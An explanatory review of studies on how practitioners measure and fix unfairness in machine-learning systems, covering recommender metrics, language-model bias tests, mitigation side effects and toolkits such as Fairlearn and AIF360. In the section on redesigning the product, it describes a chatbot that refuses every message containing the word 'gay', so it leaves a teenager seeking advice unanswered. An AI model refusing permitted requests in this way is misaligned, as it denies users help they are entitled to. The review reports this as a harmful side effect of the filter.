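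The researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart. None of the teams discussed the workshop topics in that time, even though they had volunteered to take part.

### Recommender systems and their thousands of groups

A recommender system chooses which songs, videos, products or jobs to show each person. It has to be fair to both the people who receive the recommendations and those who want their work recommended, but these aims can conflict. If a music service gives unknown artists more exposure, some listeners will get songs they like less.

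*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is based on 2022 interviews with 11 people who built recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. Unlike most of the 2019 respondents, these practitioners had plenty of metrics, but they had made them up themselves. They began with "intuition-based" measures from earlier projects and typically wrote more than five new ones for each system. About half had trouble reusing metrics that colleagues had written, because nobody had recorded what the code was for.

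Practitioners had looked at less academic work than one might expect. One had found little useful literature but admitted they hadn't had time for a serious search. Another said that even with a relevant paper, the team had to come up with a formula and program it themselves.

The number of groups was itself a problem. Two interviewees said they had thousands once they combined characteristics such as region, gender and religion, and most of these groups had very little data. Teams also have to work out which differences between groups are real, because some will appear by chance. If a team compares 1,000 groups with the overall average, using the usual 95% margin of error, about 50 will look different even if the system treats everyone alike.

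Testing a recommender system before release is also less informative than testing many other products. A team can test a new speech recogniser on old recordings, but old records don't show how people would have reacted to recommendations they never received. Interviewees therefore expected to find some biases only after release. By then the system was learning from users' reactions to its own choices, so a video could stay near the top because the system had initially placed it there.

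All 11 interviewees spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Most were neutral about having more time for it, and one said the proportion made sense because other metrics mattered more to the company. Each company had a fairness team, but it usually got involved only after release, sometimes commenting on a design that had already changed. Interviewees were much happier with their lawyers, who joined early and gave clear answers. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one said. Several wanted equally clear guidance on fairness.

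That wish is understandable but hard to grant. A lawyer can tell a team not to use a certain piece of data, but nobody can say as simply how much weight to give an unknown artist's exposure against listeners' preferences.

### Measures that are good enough

The experts interviewed by Smith and colleagues had largely stopped looking for the right answer. The researchers call this "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a satisfactory result when the best one is unattainable. They call the process of working from business constraints to such a result "pragmatic fairness".

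Several experts chose simple metrics that they could explain to executives, since managers are unlikely to support a metric they don't understand. One of them compared groups because colleagues found that easiest to follow.

Another is to use a measure that doesn't need sensitive attributes when a team lacks them. One expert mentioned the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every artist on a music service gets the same number of plays, and close to 1 if a single artist gets nearly all of them. For n artists with an average of m plays each, the formula is:

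Gini = (sum of the differences between every ordered pair of artists) ÷ (2 × n² × m)

Four artists with 10, 20, 30 and 40 plays have a Gini coefficient of 200 ÷ (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.25, whoever the artists are. If two are women with 10 and 20 plays, the women average 15 and the men average 35. If the women have 10 and 40 plays instead, both groups average 25. The coefficient is useful for noticing that a few stars get most of the attention, but it can't show whether the other artists are losing out because of their sex.

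Some teams had built their own version of the simulated users that practitioners wanted in 2019. An industry expert described a collection of test accounts with different countries, devices and interests. One account might represent a nurse in Bangladesh and follow pages for nurses there, and the team would look at what the system recommended. The expert knew this was no substitute for asking a real nurse, but the method tests the whole product and requires no personal data.

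Three experts also described how they avoided deciding how much unfairness is too much. They limited how far a business measure, such as engagement, could fall, then made the system as fair as they could within that limit. This method always produces an answer, but it sets no minimum for fairness, so if the limit is tight, the product may stay quite unfair even when everyone follows the procedure. Smith acknowledges that the reverse, improving the business measure while holding fairness steady, might be ideal.

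A team could instead ask what users would notice. One expert thought people might not notice the difference between scores of 0.05 and 0.08 on some unfairness metric but would notice one between 0.05 and 0.25. This would give the team a threshold with some meaning. It works less well where people can't compare outcomes. For example, an applicant rejected by the loan model doesn't see who else the bank approved.

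The most practical advice came from an academic who suggested writing down in plain English what a rise in the metric means, from the point of view of someone affected. The team should then ask how it could improve the metric without getting closer to its goal. The bank's selection-rate ratio fails this test because rejecting more people from group A would raise it without helping anyone in group B.

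### Why teams don't use the published tests for language models

Researchers have published many tests for representational harm in large language models. A typical one uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. Between June and August 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate such systems and asked whether they used these tests (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025).

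The 12 practitioners knew about many of the tests, but no test had more than two users among them. Five hadn't been able to use any.

Everyone cared about validity, which is whether a test measures what people think it does. One participant examined a public data set for finding gender bias in software that detects hate speech, and found that many of the examples contained words about gender but had nothing to do with gender bias. Another said every public benchmark the team used had a few entries that made no sense, which made them doubt the rest. Harvey and colleagues trace part of the problem to researchers who build a test before defining what it is for. For instance, stereotypes can be flattering as well as insulting, so a test that works for insulting ones may miss much of what a team means by stereotyping.

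Half the participants were uncomfortable with public tests in general, because a model's training data may have included the questions. Developers rarely reveal what that data contained, so a good score could mean that the model is fair or that it has memorised the answers.

All 12 had also rejected tests because they weren't specific enough to their product. Someone building an assistant for offices needed examples from work, and a general list of racial stereotypes might include none that the product would ever produce. Many teams wrote their own tests from private data instead. This is sensible for each team, but it means outsiders can't compare products or check the results.

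Participants who got a result often couldn't interpret it. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. For example, if a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 56% of pairs, it is hard to tell whether that is bad without knowing how other models score or what a user would notice. The four-fifths rule has faults, but it at least offers a threshold.

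Some practitioners put off measuring a harm when they had no idea how to fix it. This is understandable when hours are limited, but without measurements a team has little evidence to argue for time to look for a fix.

Other obstacles were unrelated to a test's quality. Customer contracts prevented some teams from sending data to outside tools, and licences prevented others from using certain data sets. One company preferred to test its AI as it tested ordinary software, with a short list of cases that must never fail. The participant from that company needed 30 such cases and didn't know how to choose them from a large benchmark.

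Nobody had rejected a test for being unreliable, although researchers have shown that many tests give different results after changes that shouldn't matter. Harvey and colleagues think most tests failed on validity or relevance before anyone considered their reliability.

These interviews can't show how common the problems are. The researchers sent cold emails to 73 people and interviewed only one of them, finding the rest of the participants mainly through contacts and social media. People who had struggled with the tests may also have been more willing to talk. But the complaints are specific and closely resemble those from 2019, when teams also searched the literature and then built their own tests.

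### What model developers publish

A team that builds on another company's language model might want to rely on that company's tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews what developers published alongside 186 model releases, up to the third quarter of 2025. It scores each release from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A 0 means the developer reported no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand what the developer did.

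The average scores for the three topics closest to fairness were low and mostly fell. (These are yearly averages of the researchers' quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models.)

| Year of release | Models | Bias and representational harm | Unequal performance between groups | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
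| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Some of this decline could come from new developers who publish very little, but Reuel and colleagues also found it within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The average for bias did rise from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, though the later figure covers only 11 models.

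The scores measure how much developers disclosed. A company could have tested thoroughly and published nothing, or described a poor test in great detail.

Outside researchers scored far higher than developers, averaging 2.64 across all topics compared with 0.77. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues scored a developer's release even if it didn't mention the topic. They found the outside studies by searching for evaluations, so nearly all of those studies had something to report.

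The study also included interviews in September 2025 with ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One person at a company said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulators. The same person said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Others blamed the lack of good tests, and one thought bias depended too much on context for a good test to exist.

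Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got more attention. Interviewees said it was easier to define and that companies feared for their reputations if a model produced it. Users can screenshot an insult from a chatbot, but they can't easily tell whether it serves some people slightly worse than others, because each user sees only their own conversation.

Better reports from developers would help product teams choose a model, but the teams would still need to run their own tests. The practitioners who spoke to Harvey and colleagues needed to know how their product behaved with its particular instructions and users, which a model's developer can't test before the product exists.

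## Choosing a fix that does not cause new harm

Once a team has measured a difference between groups, it can collect more data, change how it trains the model, adjust the model's outputs, redesign the product or leave things as they are. The practitioners Holstein and colleagues interviewed often struggled to choose because they couldn't tell what had caused the problem. Some of their teams had wasted a lot of time and money on dead ends.

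Few survey respondents had got as far as choosing, since only about 56 of them (21%) were on teams that had tried a fix.

| What respondents reported | Share | People, if the base is those 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Help comparing strategies would be at least "very" useful | 54% | about 30 |
| Help deciding between data and model would be | 63% | about 35 |
| Estimates of how much more data they need would be | 66% | about 37 |
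| Warnings of side effects for users would be | 71% | about 40 |
| Had tried designs that limit the worst harm | 40% | about 22 |

The paper links only the first figure to the 56. It does not give the number of people who answered the questions behind the other figures. That number can be at most about 82, because respondents saw questions about fixes only if their team had found an issue.

### Finding the cause first

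Two image-captioning teams in the study took opposite approaches to collecting more data. A developer on one said it was typically a "last resort" because of the cost, while a product manager on the other said the team started there by default. Either approach can waste money if the team doesn't know which part of the system is at fault. The translation manager who wanted a hundred more examples of each complaint also wanted help to "identify the component where we mess up".

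In an image captioner, the fault could lie in the vision model or the language model. To check the language model, a team could give it the labels "white coat" and "stethoscope", once with "man" and once with "woman". If the word "nurse" appears only with "woman", the language model has learned the stereotype. More photographs of female doctors will then help only if the team also retrains the language model on the captions for those photographs.

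### How much more data is enough

When a model is biased because it has seen too few examples of some group, adding more of them removes the cause. For *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 people from four AI projects about how they find and handle bias. One had worked on a model that recognised actions only when white people performed them, and thought the main remedy was more diverse data. Another had tried to balance the data but said balanced data isn't always available.

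The product manager whose team started with data told Holstein and colleagues that deciding how much to collect was "just hope and trial and error", guided by the developers' experience. A developer on the same team said the first estimate was often wrong. Finding out could take two weeks, so three wrong guesses would take six weeks, and the team would also have to pay for the data.

A team can better estimate how much more data would help by training the model on parts of the data it already has. Suppose the error rate for a group is 30% with 250 of its examples, 24% with 500 and 20% with 1,000. The first doubling removed 6 points and the second removed 4, two-thirds as much. If that pattern continues, 2,000 examples will bring the error rate to about 17% and 8,000 to about 14%. The remaining gains add up to only 8 points, so the rate will never fall below 12%, and a team aiming for 10%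 would need a different fix. Real results are noisier, especially for small groups, but even a rough curve could save a team from paying for data that can't solve its problem.

More data also doesn't help when the labels are biased. If the essay-scoring team was right to distrust its paid scorers, training the model on another thousand essays they scored would only reinforce their bias.

### Changing the training or the outputs

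*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) sorts technical fixes by whether a team applies them before, during or after training. Collecting or rebalancing data comes before. During training, a team can change the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In its simplest form, the new objective is:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

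The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap adds to a model's score, and training favours the lower score. Suppose one version of a model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 14 points, and another has an error rate of 12% and a gap of 4 points. With λ at 0.1, the first version scores 11.4 and the second 12.4, so training favours the first. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 17 and 14, so training favours the second. The penalty may take little computing, but someone has to choose λ and decide which gap to measure. Training can also close the gap by making the model worse for the group it served well. The penalty makes the model rely less on the old pattern in the data but does not remove that pattern.

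After training, a team can change how a model's scores are used without changing the model itself. A bank that normally approves applicants with at least a 50% estimated chance of repaying could lower the threshold to 45% for one group. This is quick and doesn't require retraining, which helps a team that bought its model. However, two applicants who both score 47% would get different decisions because of their group, and the bank would need to know each applicant's group when it decides. Many American lenders don't have that information.

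Whether a lower threshold hides the cause depends on why the scores differ. It corrects an error if the model underestimates how often the group repays, but if the scores are accurate, it leads to more loans that people can't pay back.

Deng and colleagues report that interviews from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found practitioners who wanted to use fairness tools but didn't understand the difference between a fix during training and one afterwards. In a 2022 study they describe, participants who regarded sex as a sensitive attribute tried to remove bias by deleting that attribute from the data. This leaves stand-ins for sex, such as a women's college on a CV, and if the team also deletes the attribute from its test data, it can no longer check whether a gap between men and women remains.

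### Redesigning the product

The captioning team in the 2019 study stopped its software from calling female doctors nurses by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". This needed no new data, but the software's training data was still unbalanced, so it might still call a female pilot a flight attendant. Blind users also no longer learn whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, even when a name badge in the picture makes it clear.

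Still, the fix does more than hide the problem. A photograph of someone in scrubs often doesn't show whether they are a doctor or a nurse, so the old captions were partly guesses, influenced by the person's sex. The new wording avoids guessing. It would be a poor fix for a system that had good evidence of someone's job but didn't use it.

Holstein and colleagues call designs that limit the worst harm "fail-soft". When one practitioner's team planned what its product would do with a model's output, such as sending a personalised message, it imagined what would happen if the output was wrong. Suppose a tutoring model wrongly decides that a pupil is struggling. An optional exercise would waste ten minutes, while a move to a remedial class could set the pupil back a year. If the product only offers the exercise, the model may still make this mistake more often for one group, but each mistake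 does much less harm.

Several teams preferred many small patches to a single deep change because they feared side effects. A patch can be enough for a one-off error, but interviewees said that blocking particular outputs, or responses to particular inputs, sometimes harmed certain groups of users. For example, a chatbot that refuses every message containing the word "gay" won't repeat insults about gay people, but it also won't answer a gay teenager who uses the word when asking for advice. The block hides the cause of the insults, and the team will see fewer complaints about them and may not notice the refusals.

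### Looking for side effects

The developer who complained about two-week waits had also seen changes to data or models that improved fairness metrics but made the product worse for some users, who noticed the difference in their particular situation. Boufaied and colleagues cite several later studies with similar findings.

The side effects of a fix are easier to study in language models because researchers can apply the fix and rerun the same tests. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tried four fixes on ten models. Two of the fixes subtract a "bias direction" from the numbers inside the model, one edits the model's weights, and one adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. They aimed each fix at one kind of stereotype at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), then tested the model on all four kinds.

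The test offers three ways to continue a sentence about, say, a Hispanic neighbour: a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant remark about dogs. Coherence (C) is the percentage of cases where the model gives one of the sensible continuations a higher probability than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score (S) is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, ideally 50. The overall score combines them:

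overall score = C × (the smaller of S and 100 − S) ÷ 50

A model with C at 90 and S at 60 has an overall score of 72. If a fix lowers S to 54 and C to 75, the model is less stereotyped, but its overall score drops to 69.

Only 20.6% of the 160 experiments significantly improved the overall score for the kind of stereotype they targeted. The score for the other kinds got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 checks. On the measure of stereotyping alone, editing the weights lowered the targeted score in 29 of 40 runs. The other three fixes each lowered it in 14 to 18 of 40 runs, no more often than random changes would.

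These results come from small models, with one to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence. The religion test had only 78 examples, so changing one answer moves its stereotype score by more than a point. The study is a good reason to test for side effects, but its percentages may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial products.

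A fix can also do less damage than these did. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that lowered stereotype scores by 12 to 16 points on four models while changing coherence by at most 1.42. Most of the rival methods tested also reduced stereotyping, but they significantly reduced coherence. The method's developers produced these figures and had an interest in a good result.

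How a team tests a fix can matter as much as which fix it chooses. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) measured how models judge people by their dialect. Extra training mostly reduced the bias when the model made one judgement at a time. When the model compared dialects directly, the same training reduced the bias for traits such as rudeness and aggression but increased it for intelligence, politeness and laziness. A company that tested only single judgements could miss this bias in a recruitment tool that ranks candidates side by side.

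Existing tools therefore only partly predict a fix's side effects. Chand and colleagues recommend their procedure as a routine check before release, and it can reveal when a fix for one group harms another. But a team has to build the fix before testing it. The procedure also measures preferences between sentences, whereas the 71% in Holstein's survey wanted to know what users would experience. Deng and colleagues found that researchers were still asking for tools to help teams turn a fairness measurement into a concrete next step, and their paper describes no tool that forecasts how users will react to a fix. Until one exists, a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and ask people from the affected groups to review the outputs that changed.

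### Leaving the problem alone

Holstein and colleagues accept that leaving a problem unfixed may sometimes be the best option, if the fix would harm users more than the problem does. Like the users who objected to changes in the "CEO" image search, some practitioners have moral doubts about intervening at all.

Not intervening has almost no downside for the team at first, which is a reason to be suspicious of that choice. The harm falls on the people the product serves badly. The cause remains, but the team can be open about it by recording the problem, warning customers that the product works less well for some people, and setting a date to look again. A team that does none of these things has probably just dropped the issue.

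### What practitioners use and what they find costly

Two later surveys asked practitioners about a wider range of methods. In May and June 2023, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, asked 117 professionals at which stages of development it was useful to address fairness. Data analysis and experimentation ranked first, chosen by 89 people (76%), and building the model ranked slightly below the other stages. But more than 75% chose each stage, so the ranking means little. The question was also about where fairness work would be useful, which may differ from where teams do it.

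The same respondents generally ranked fairness below qualities such as accuracy and security, though the ranking varied by field. In law, for instance, they put fairness above accuracy. Some described setting a required level of fairness and then keeping accuracy reasonable. The experts who described "pragmatic fairness" started instead by limiting the loss to the business.

In *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective* (2025), Voria, Sellitto and colleagues asked 155 practitioners to rate 28 practices for use, effort and effect on fairness. They split the practices among three questionnaires, so only 47 to 56 people rated each practice. They then used a computer program to group practices with similar ratings. In the table, "mixed" means that answers were spread fairly evenly from low to high.

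| Practice | Effect | Use | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing data between groups | Average to high | Towards high | Mixed |
| Searching data for signs of discrimination | High | Towards high | Average to high |
| Training for accuracy on each group as a separate task | Towards high | Towards high | Towards very high |
| Setting fairness requirements through interviews, surveys and focus groups | High | Average | Towards very high |
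| Balancing fairness against other goals mathematically | Towards high | Mixed | Towards very high |
| Adjusting outputs after training | High | Average | Mixed |

The four most used practices all concern data preparation, which fits the 2019 finding that teams most often tried collecting more data. The three practices that respondents found most laborious also come early in development. Effort alone doesn't explain which practices people use, though. Training on each group as a separate task is among the most used practices and also among the most laborious. Adjusting outputs scored well for effect and wasn't especially laborious, but respondents reported only average use of it. Voria and colleagues suggest that practitioners favour methods that fit their normal work.

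These ratings are opinions, and nobody checked whether the practices had made a product fairer. Most respondents had been in their current role for three years or less, and the list included obscure techniques such as mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to find the cause of unfairness. Yet only about 5% of answers were "I have no idea". Voria and colleagues take this as a sign of expertise, but some respondents may have guessed.

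One respondent wrote that training on fair data could bring the biggest improvement, but it would mean throwing away a lot of existing data and having to "restart from zero". The team could also no longer compare new results with its earlier experiments.

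## What happens when practitioners use fairness toolkits and checklists

A fairness toolkit is a free software package that collects fairness metrics and fixes, so a data scientist can compare groups or adjust a model with a few lines of code. Three well-known toolkits are IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Google's What-If Tool and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. Toolkits save a lot of work, but they also let people run calculations they don't understand. Researchers have seen this several times while watching practitioners use them.

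### Three toolkits and one set of hospital records

The practice data that Fairlearn offers includes records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. A team could use them to predict which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, so that staff can arrange extra care. Suppose it has trained a model and tested it on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and that 100 patients in each group came back. The model flagged 60 of those women and 45 of those men. It also flagged 90 women and 90 men who didn't come back. (These numbers are invented.)

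With Fairlearn, the team would work roughly like this:

1. It supplies three columns: who came back, whom the model flagged, and each patient's sex. It can supply the sex column here even if the model never used it.
2. It chooses some metrics, and Fairlearn calculates each one for all patients and for each group.
3. It can split the patients further, for instance into older and younger women, and estimate how much each figure could be off by chance.
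4. If it finds a gap it wants to close, it picks a mitigation method and runs the comparison again.

The second step would produce something like this:

| Metric | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 15% | 13.5% | 1.5 points |
| Correct predictions | 87% | 85.5% | 1.5 points |
| Patients flagged, among those who didn't come back | 10% | 10% | none |
| Patients flagged, among those who came back | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
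| Flags that proved correct | 40% | 33% | 7 points |

The 15-point gap should matter most to patients, because 15 more men than women go home without extra care they needed. With only 100 returning patients in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small.

Three of Fairlearn's four kinds of mitigation change the data, the training or the thresholds for each group, like the fixes already described. The fourth, adversarial mitigation, trains a second model to infer each patient's sex from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is accurate.

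AIF360 does a similar job but requires more decisions at the start. The team has to say which outcome is favourable, which is hard because the model's flag stands for both extra care, which is good, and coming back to hospital, which is bad. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 0.90 (13.5 ÷ 15) if the team calls a flag favourable and 0.98 (85 ÷ 86.5) if it calls the absence of a flag favourable, although the model and the patients are the same.

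One of AIF360's fixes, reweighing, changes how much each training record counts:

weight = share expected if sex and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual share

Suppose the training records show 100 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men coming back. If sex and outcome were unrelated, returning men would make up 3.75% of the records (half of 7.5%). They make up 2.5%, so each gets a weight of 1.5, while each returning woman gets 0.75. After weighting, both groups have a return rate of 7.5%. The weights are the same whether the hospital lost track of men who went back to a different hospital or men actually come back less often. The correction is sensible in the first case, but in the second it teaches the model to overestimate men's risk.

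According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, the metrics work as soon as someone installs the package, but some mitigation methods need extra software.

The What-If Tool is for people who don't want to write code. *The What-If Tool*, Google's launch post, describes good practitioners as detectives who ask how changing one record would affect the prediction. A nurse on the hospital team could open a patient's record, change the age or sex, and see whether the model still flags that patient. The nurse could also compare the model's results for different groups.

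### Which toolkits still get updates

A toolkit needs regular repairs because the software it depends on keeps changing. The notes for version 0.6.1 of AIF360 (2024), for instance, list a fix needed after NumPy, a Python arithmetic package, dropped a feature that AIF360 used.

Fairlearn is actively maintained. piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists new versions in October 2025 and June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for the next one. AIF360 is much less active. It joined an open-source foundation, LF AI (2020), as an incubation project, but the package index DepScope still listed 0.6.1 as the latest version in May 2026, two years after its release. The What-If Tool's package for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code, was still at version 1.8.1 on PyPI's *witwidget* page in August 2026.

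When Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, checked in May 2025, AIF360's code had last changed in December 2024 and the What-If Tool's in September 2024. Neither project had formally closed. A team starting now would be safer with Fairlearn, because with either of the other tools the team might have to make repairs itself.

Most fairness tools are less actively maintained than Fairlearn, AIF360 and the What-If Tool. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) started from ten known tools, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for more, and found 62 in total. Only 32%, or about 20, had seen any change to their code in the previous year, including those three. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025), which examined 50 projects, also found that some were much better maintained than others.

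### Watching people use a toolkit

*Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee, 2021) presented research with Jatinder Singh on whether toolkits suited commercial work. Lee and Singh compared six toolkits and asked practitioners about their needs in a focus group, interviews and a survey. According to a summary by Thirunahari, practitioners found the toolkits hard to learn and got little guidance on choosing a metric. Some results gave them too much information, others oversimplified, and colleagues without technical training needed a "translation". The toolkits also covered only part of the development pipeline and were hard to connect to a team's existing software. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms".

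*Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) gives some reason to take that warning seriously. In the study, 20 practitioners used toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced their decisions but presented results poorly, so confusing displays could do harm.

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), researchers surveyed 56 people and asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while using a toolkit, so that they could hear the reasons for the practitioners' choices. Most of the 11 copied example code. Many programmers learn this way, but the copied code keeps the example's metric and groups, which somebody chose for a different product.

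Some participants also changed the task to fit the toolkit. For instance, a hospital team that predicts how many days each patient will stay might instead predict whether the stay will be longer than a week, because many fairness metrics work only with yes-or-no predictions. An 8-day stay then counts the same as a 40-day stay, so the team may never see it if the model is badly wrong about the longest stays in one group.

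In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues compared practitioners with and without experience of fairness toolkits. They interviewed 30 between April and June 2022, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, 9 had used AIF360 and 10 had no practical experience of measuring fairness. Everyone got a design brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to cut costs by predicting readmissions. The 10 newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

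Before the tutorial, the newcomers didn't naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they talked about whether their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and started thinking about fixes. Experienced users said the toolkits mainly saved them time and helped them explain fairness to business colleagues who can't code.

The toolkit may not fully explain the newcomers' progress. By the second task, they had also spent an hour or more answering questions about harm, and one said this discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. Balayn and colleagues had no group that did both tasks without a tutorial, so the two effects are hard to separate. They found no sign that the toolkits made people think more, or less, about harms other than unfair outputs, such as whether the hospital should build the model at all.

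### Deleting the sex column

Nine of the 11 practitioners in the 2022 think-aloud study regarded sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine dropped or ignored such columns. This can fail to prevent discrimination for two reasons, even though a model that doesn't know a patient's sex seems unable to discriminate by it.

Other columns can stand in for sex, like the women's college on a CV. Suppose three columns in the hospital data, perhaps a medicine, a diagnosis and a department, each contain a value that is three times as common among women as among men. If the columns are otherwise unrelated and the data has equal numbers of each sex, the odds that a patient with all three values is a woman are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. Real hospital records have many more columns. The model can largely learn the same patterns from these columns as it would have from the sex column,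 without working out anyone's sex as a separate step.

The other reason is that the same fact can mean different things for different groups. A haemoglobin level that is normal for a woman can be a sign of anaemia in a man. A model given each patient's sex can learn this. Without that information, it has to treat the same level as equally worrying in everyone, so it may miss anaemia in men. Deleting the column could therefore create the kind of gap the team was trying to prevent. Deng and colleagues note that fairness researchers call the alternative, deliberately using the sensitive attribute, "fairness through awareness".

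The mistake is also easy to miss with a toolkit. A team might use the What-If Tool to change a patient's sex and see whether the prediction changes. If the model doesn't use sex as an input, the prediction can't change, so the model will pass this test no matter how many returning men it misses. Fairlearn would show the gap if the team had kept the sex column for testing.

### Running every metric

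Twelve of the 30 practitioners interviewed by Balayn and colleagues used the toolkits without questioning them. They ran every fairness metric available without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the task. They declared the model satisfactory once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
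| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| A lot | 2 of 11 |

In the hospital example, a team that ran all five metrics could truthfully report that the model flags men and women who don't need extra care at the same rate, and that the ratio of flagged patients, 0.90, is above the four-fifths threshold, without mentioning the men the model misses. This could happen without any dishonesty, because someone who doesn't know what the metrics mean has no particular reason to worry about the one with the bad result. The more metrics a toolkit offers, the more likely it is that some will look fine.

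A team can protect itself by writing down which metric matters, and why, before seeing any results. This takes some knowledge of the product but very little mathematics. In this case, it is enough to know that the model is meant to get care to people who would otherwise return within a month.

How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter, as did how much experience they had. About half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without reflecting on what they meant. All ten who had dealt more with researchers or multidisciplinary teams judged their choices by the specific use case. Four participants had taken machine-learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits, but they didn't reflect on any harm during the interview. These groups are small, and people who already think critically may be more likely to seek out researchers. Still, the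 pattern suggests that a software tutorial is not enough.

### Box-ticking and the growth in toolkit use

Balayn and colleagues report that 55% of the practitioners with more fairness experience had explicit concerns about toolkits, for instance that they narrow people's thinking. One said that "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". But another thought toolkits do the most good by offering so many options that people realise fairness is difficult.

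The interviews support part of the first view. They show individuals using toolkits superficially on a practice task, with no real patients and no manager waiting for the answer. Participants described companies using the results to approve products without proper scrutiny, but the interviews don't show this directly. The newcomers hadn't been checking for fairness at all before they used the toolkit, so even a shallow check was a small improvement, as long as nobody treated it as proof that the model was fair. A company that does treat it as proof may stop looking for problems, and could then be worse off than one that knows it hasn't checked.

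Practitioners have become more familiar with fairness toolkits. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in studies before 2022 often hadn't used toolkits or even heard of them. Studies since 2023 describe people who use toolkits in their daily work, adapt them and audit products with them. Practitioners praise toolkits for making it easier to start, because they no longer have to program everything themselves. The review also cites research by Voria and colleagues in which fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, particularly where their organisation helped them learn to use the tools. That group's work includes *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), about why practitioners adopt toolkits.

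The growth is hard to measure. The evidence for it comes mostly from comparing interviews with different people in different years, and some studies recruit from a toolkit's own users, as Balayn and colleagues did through the toolkits' official chat channels. A count of how many product teams run a fairness toolkit before each release would be stronger evidence.

Greater use of fairness toolkits hasn't stopped practitioners from misusing them, and they misuse other tools too. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study of tools meant to explain a model's predictions. Data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away the model's suspicious behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same pattern.

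Standard toolkits also remain much better suited to models that sort people into categories, like the hospital's, than to chatbots. A team that ran its chatbot's yes-or-no content filter through Fairlearn would learn something about the filter but little about how the chatbot treats people.

### Checklists

A checklist is a set of questions for a team to answer. Deon, an ethics checklist for data projects, is one of the tools that Mim and colleagues found still active. It doesn't calculate anything, and its makers say they want to "provoke discussion". Checklists avoid some of the problems with toolkits because nobody can mistake a question for a measurement, but people can tick a box without having the discussion.

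Michael Madaio and three other researchers developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners for their 2020 paper, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals who were already pushing for fairness. An engineer who wants a week to compare results across groups would find it easier to point to an item on an agreed list than to ask a manager for a favour.

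Practitioners at the time rarely used such lists in their daily work. According to Deng and colleagues, the 2020 study is one of several in which people feared that responsible AI work would become a "check-the-box" exercise, especially when they lacked time to do it properly. The review describes companies that have since made compliance checklists mandatory. A mandatory checklist gives the engineer a stronger argument, but it also gives busy colleagues a reason to tick the boxes as fast as possible.

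Practitioners have to adapt general checklists substantially. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a 2024 study by Madaio and other researchers, examines how practitioners fit a fairness checklist to their own products. Data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into tools they already used. Deng and colleagues see this as a notable change from 2020.

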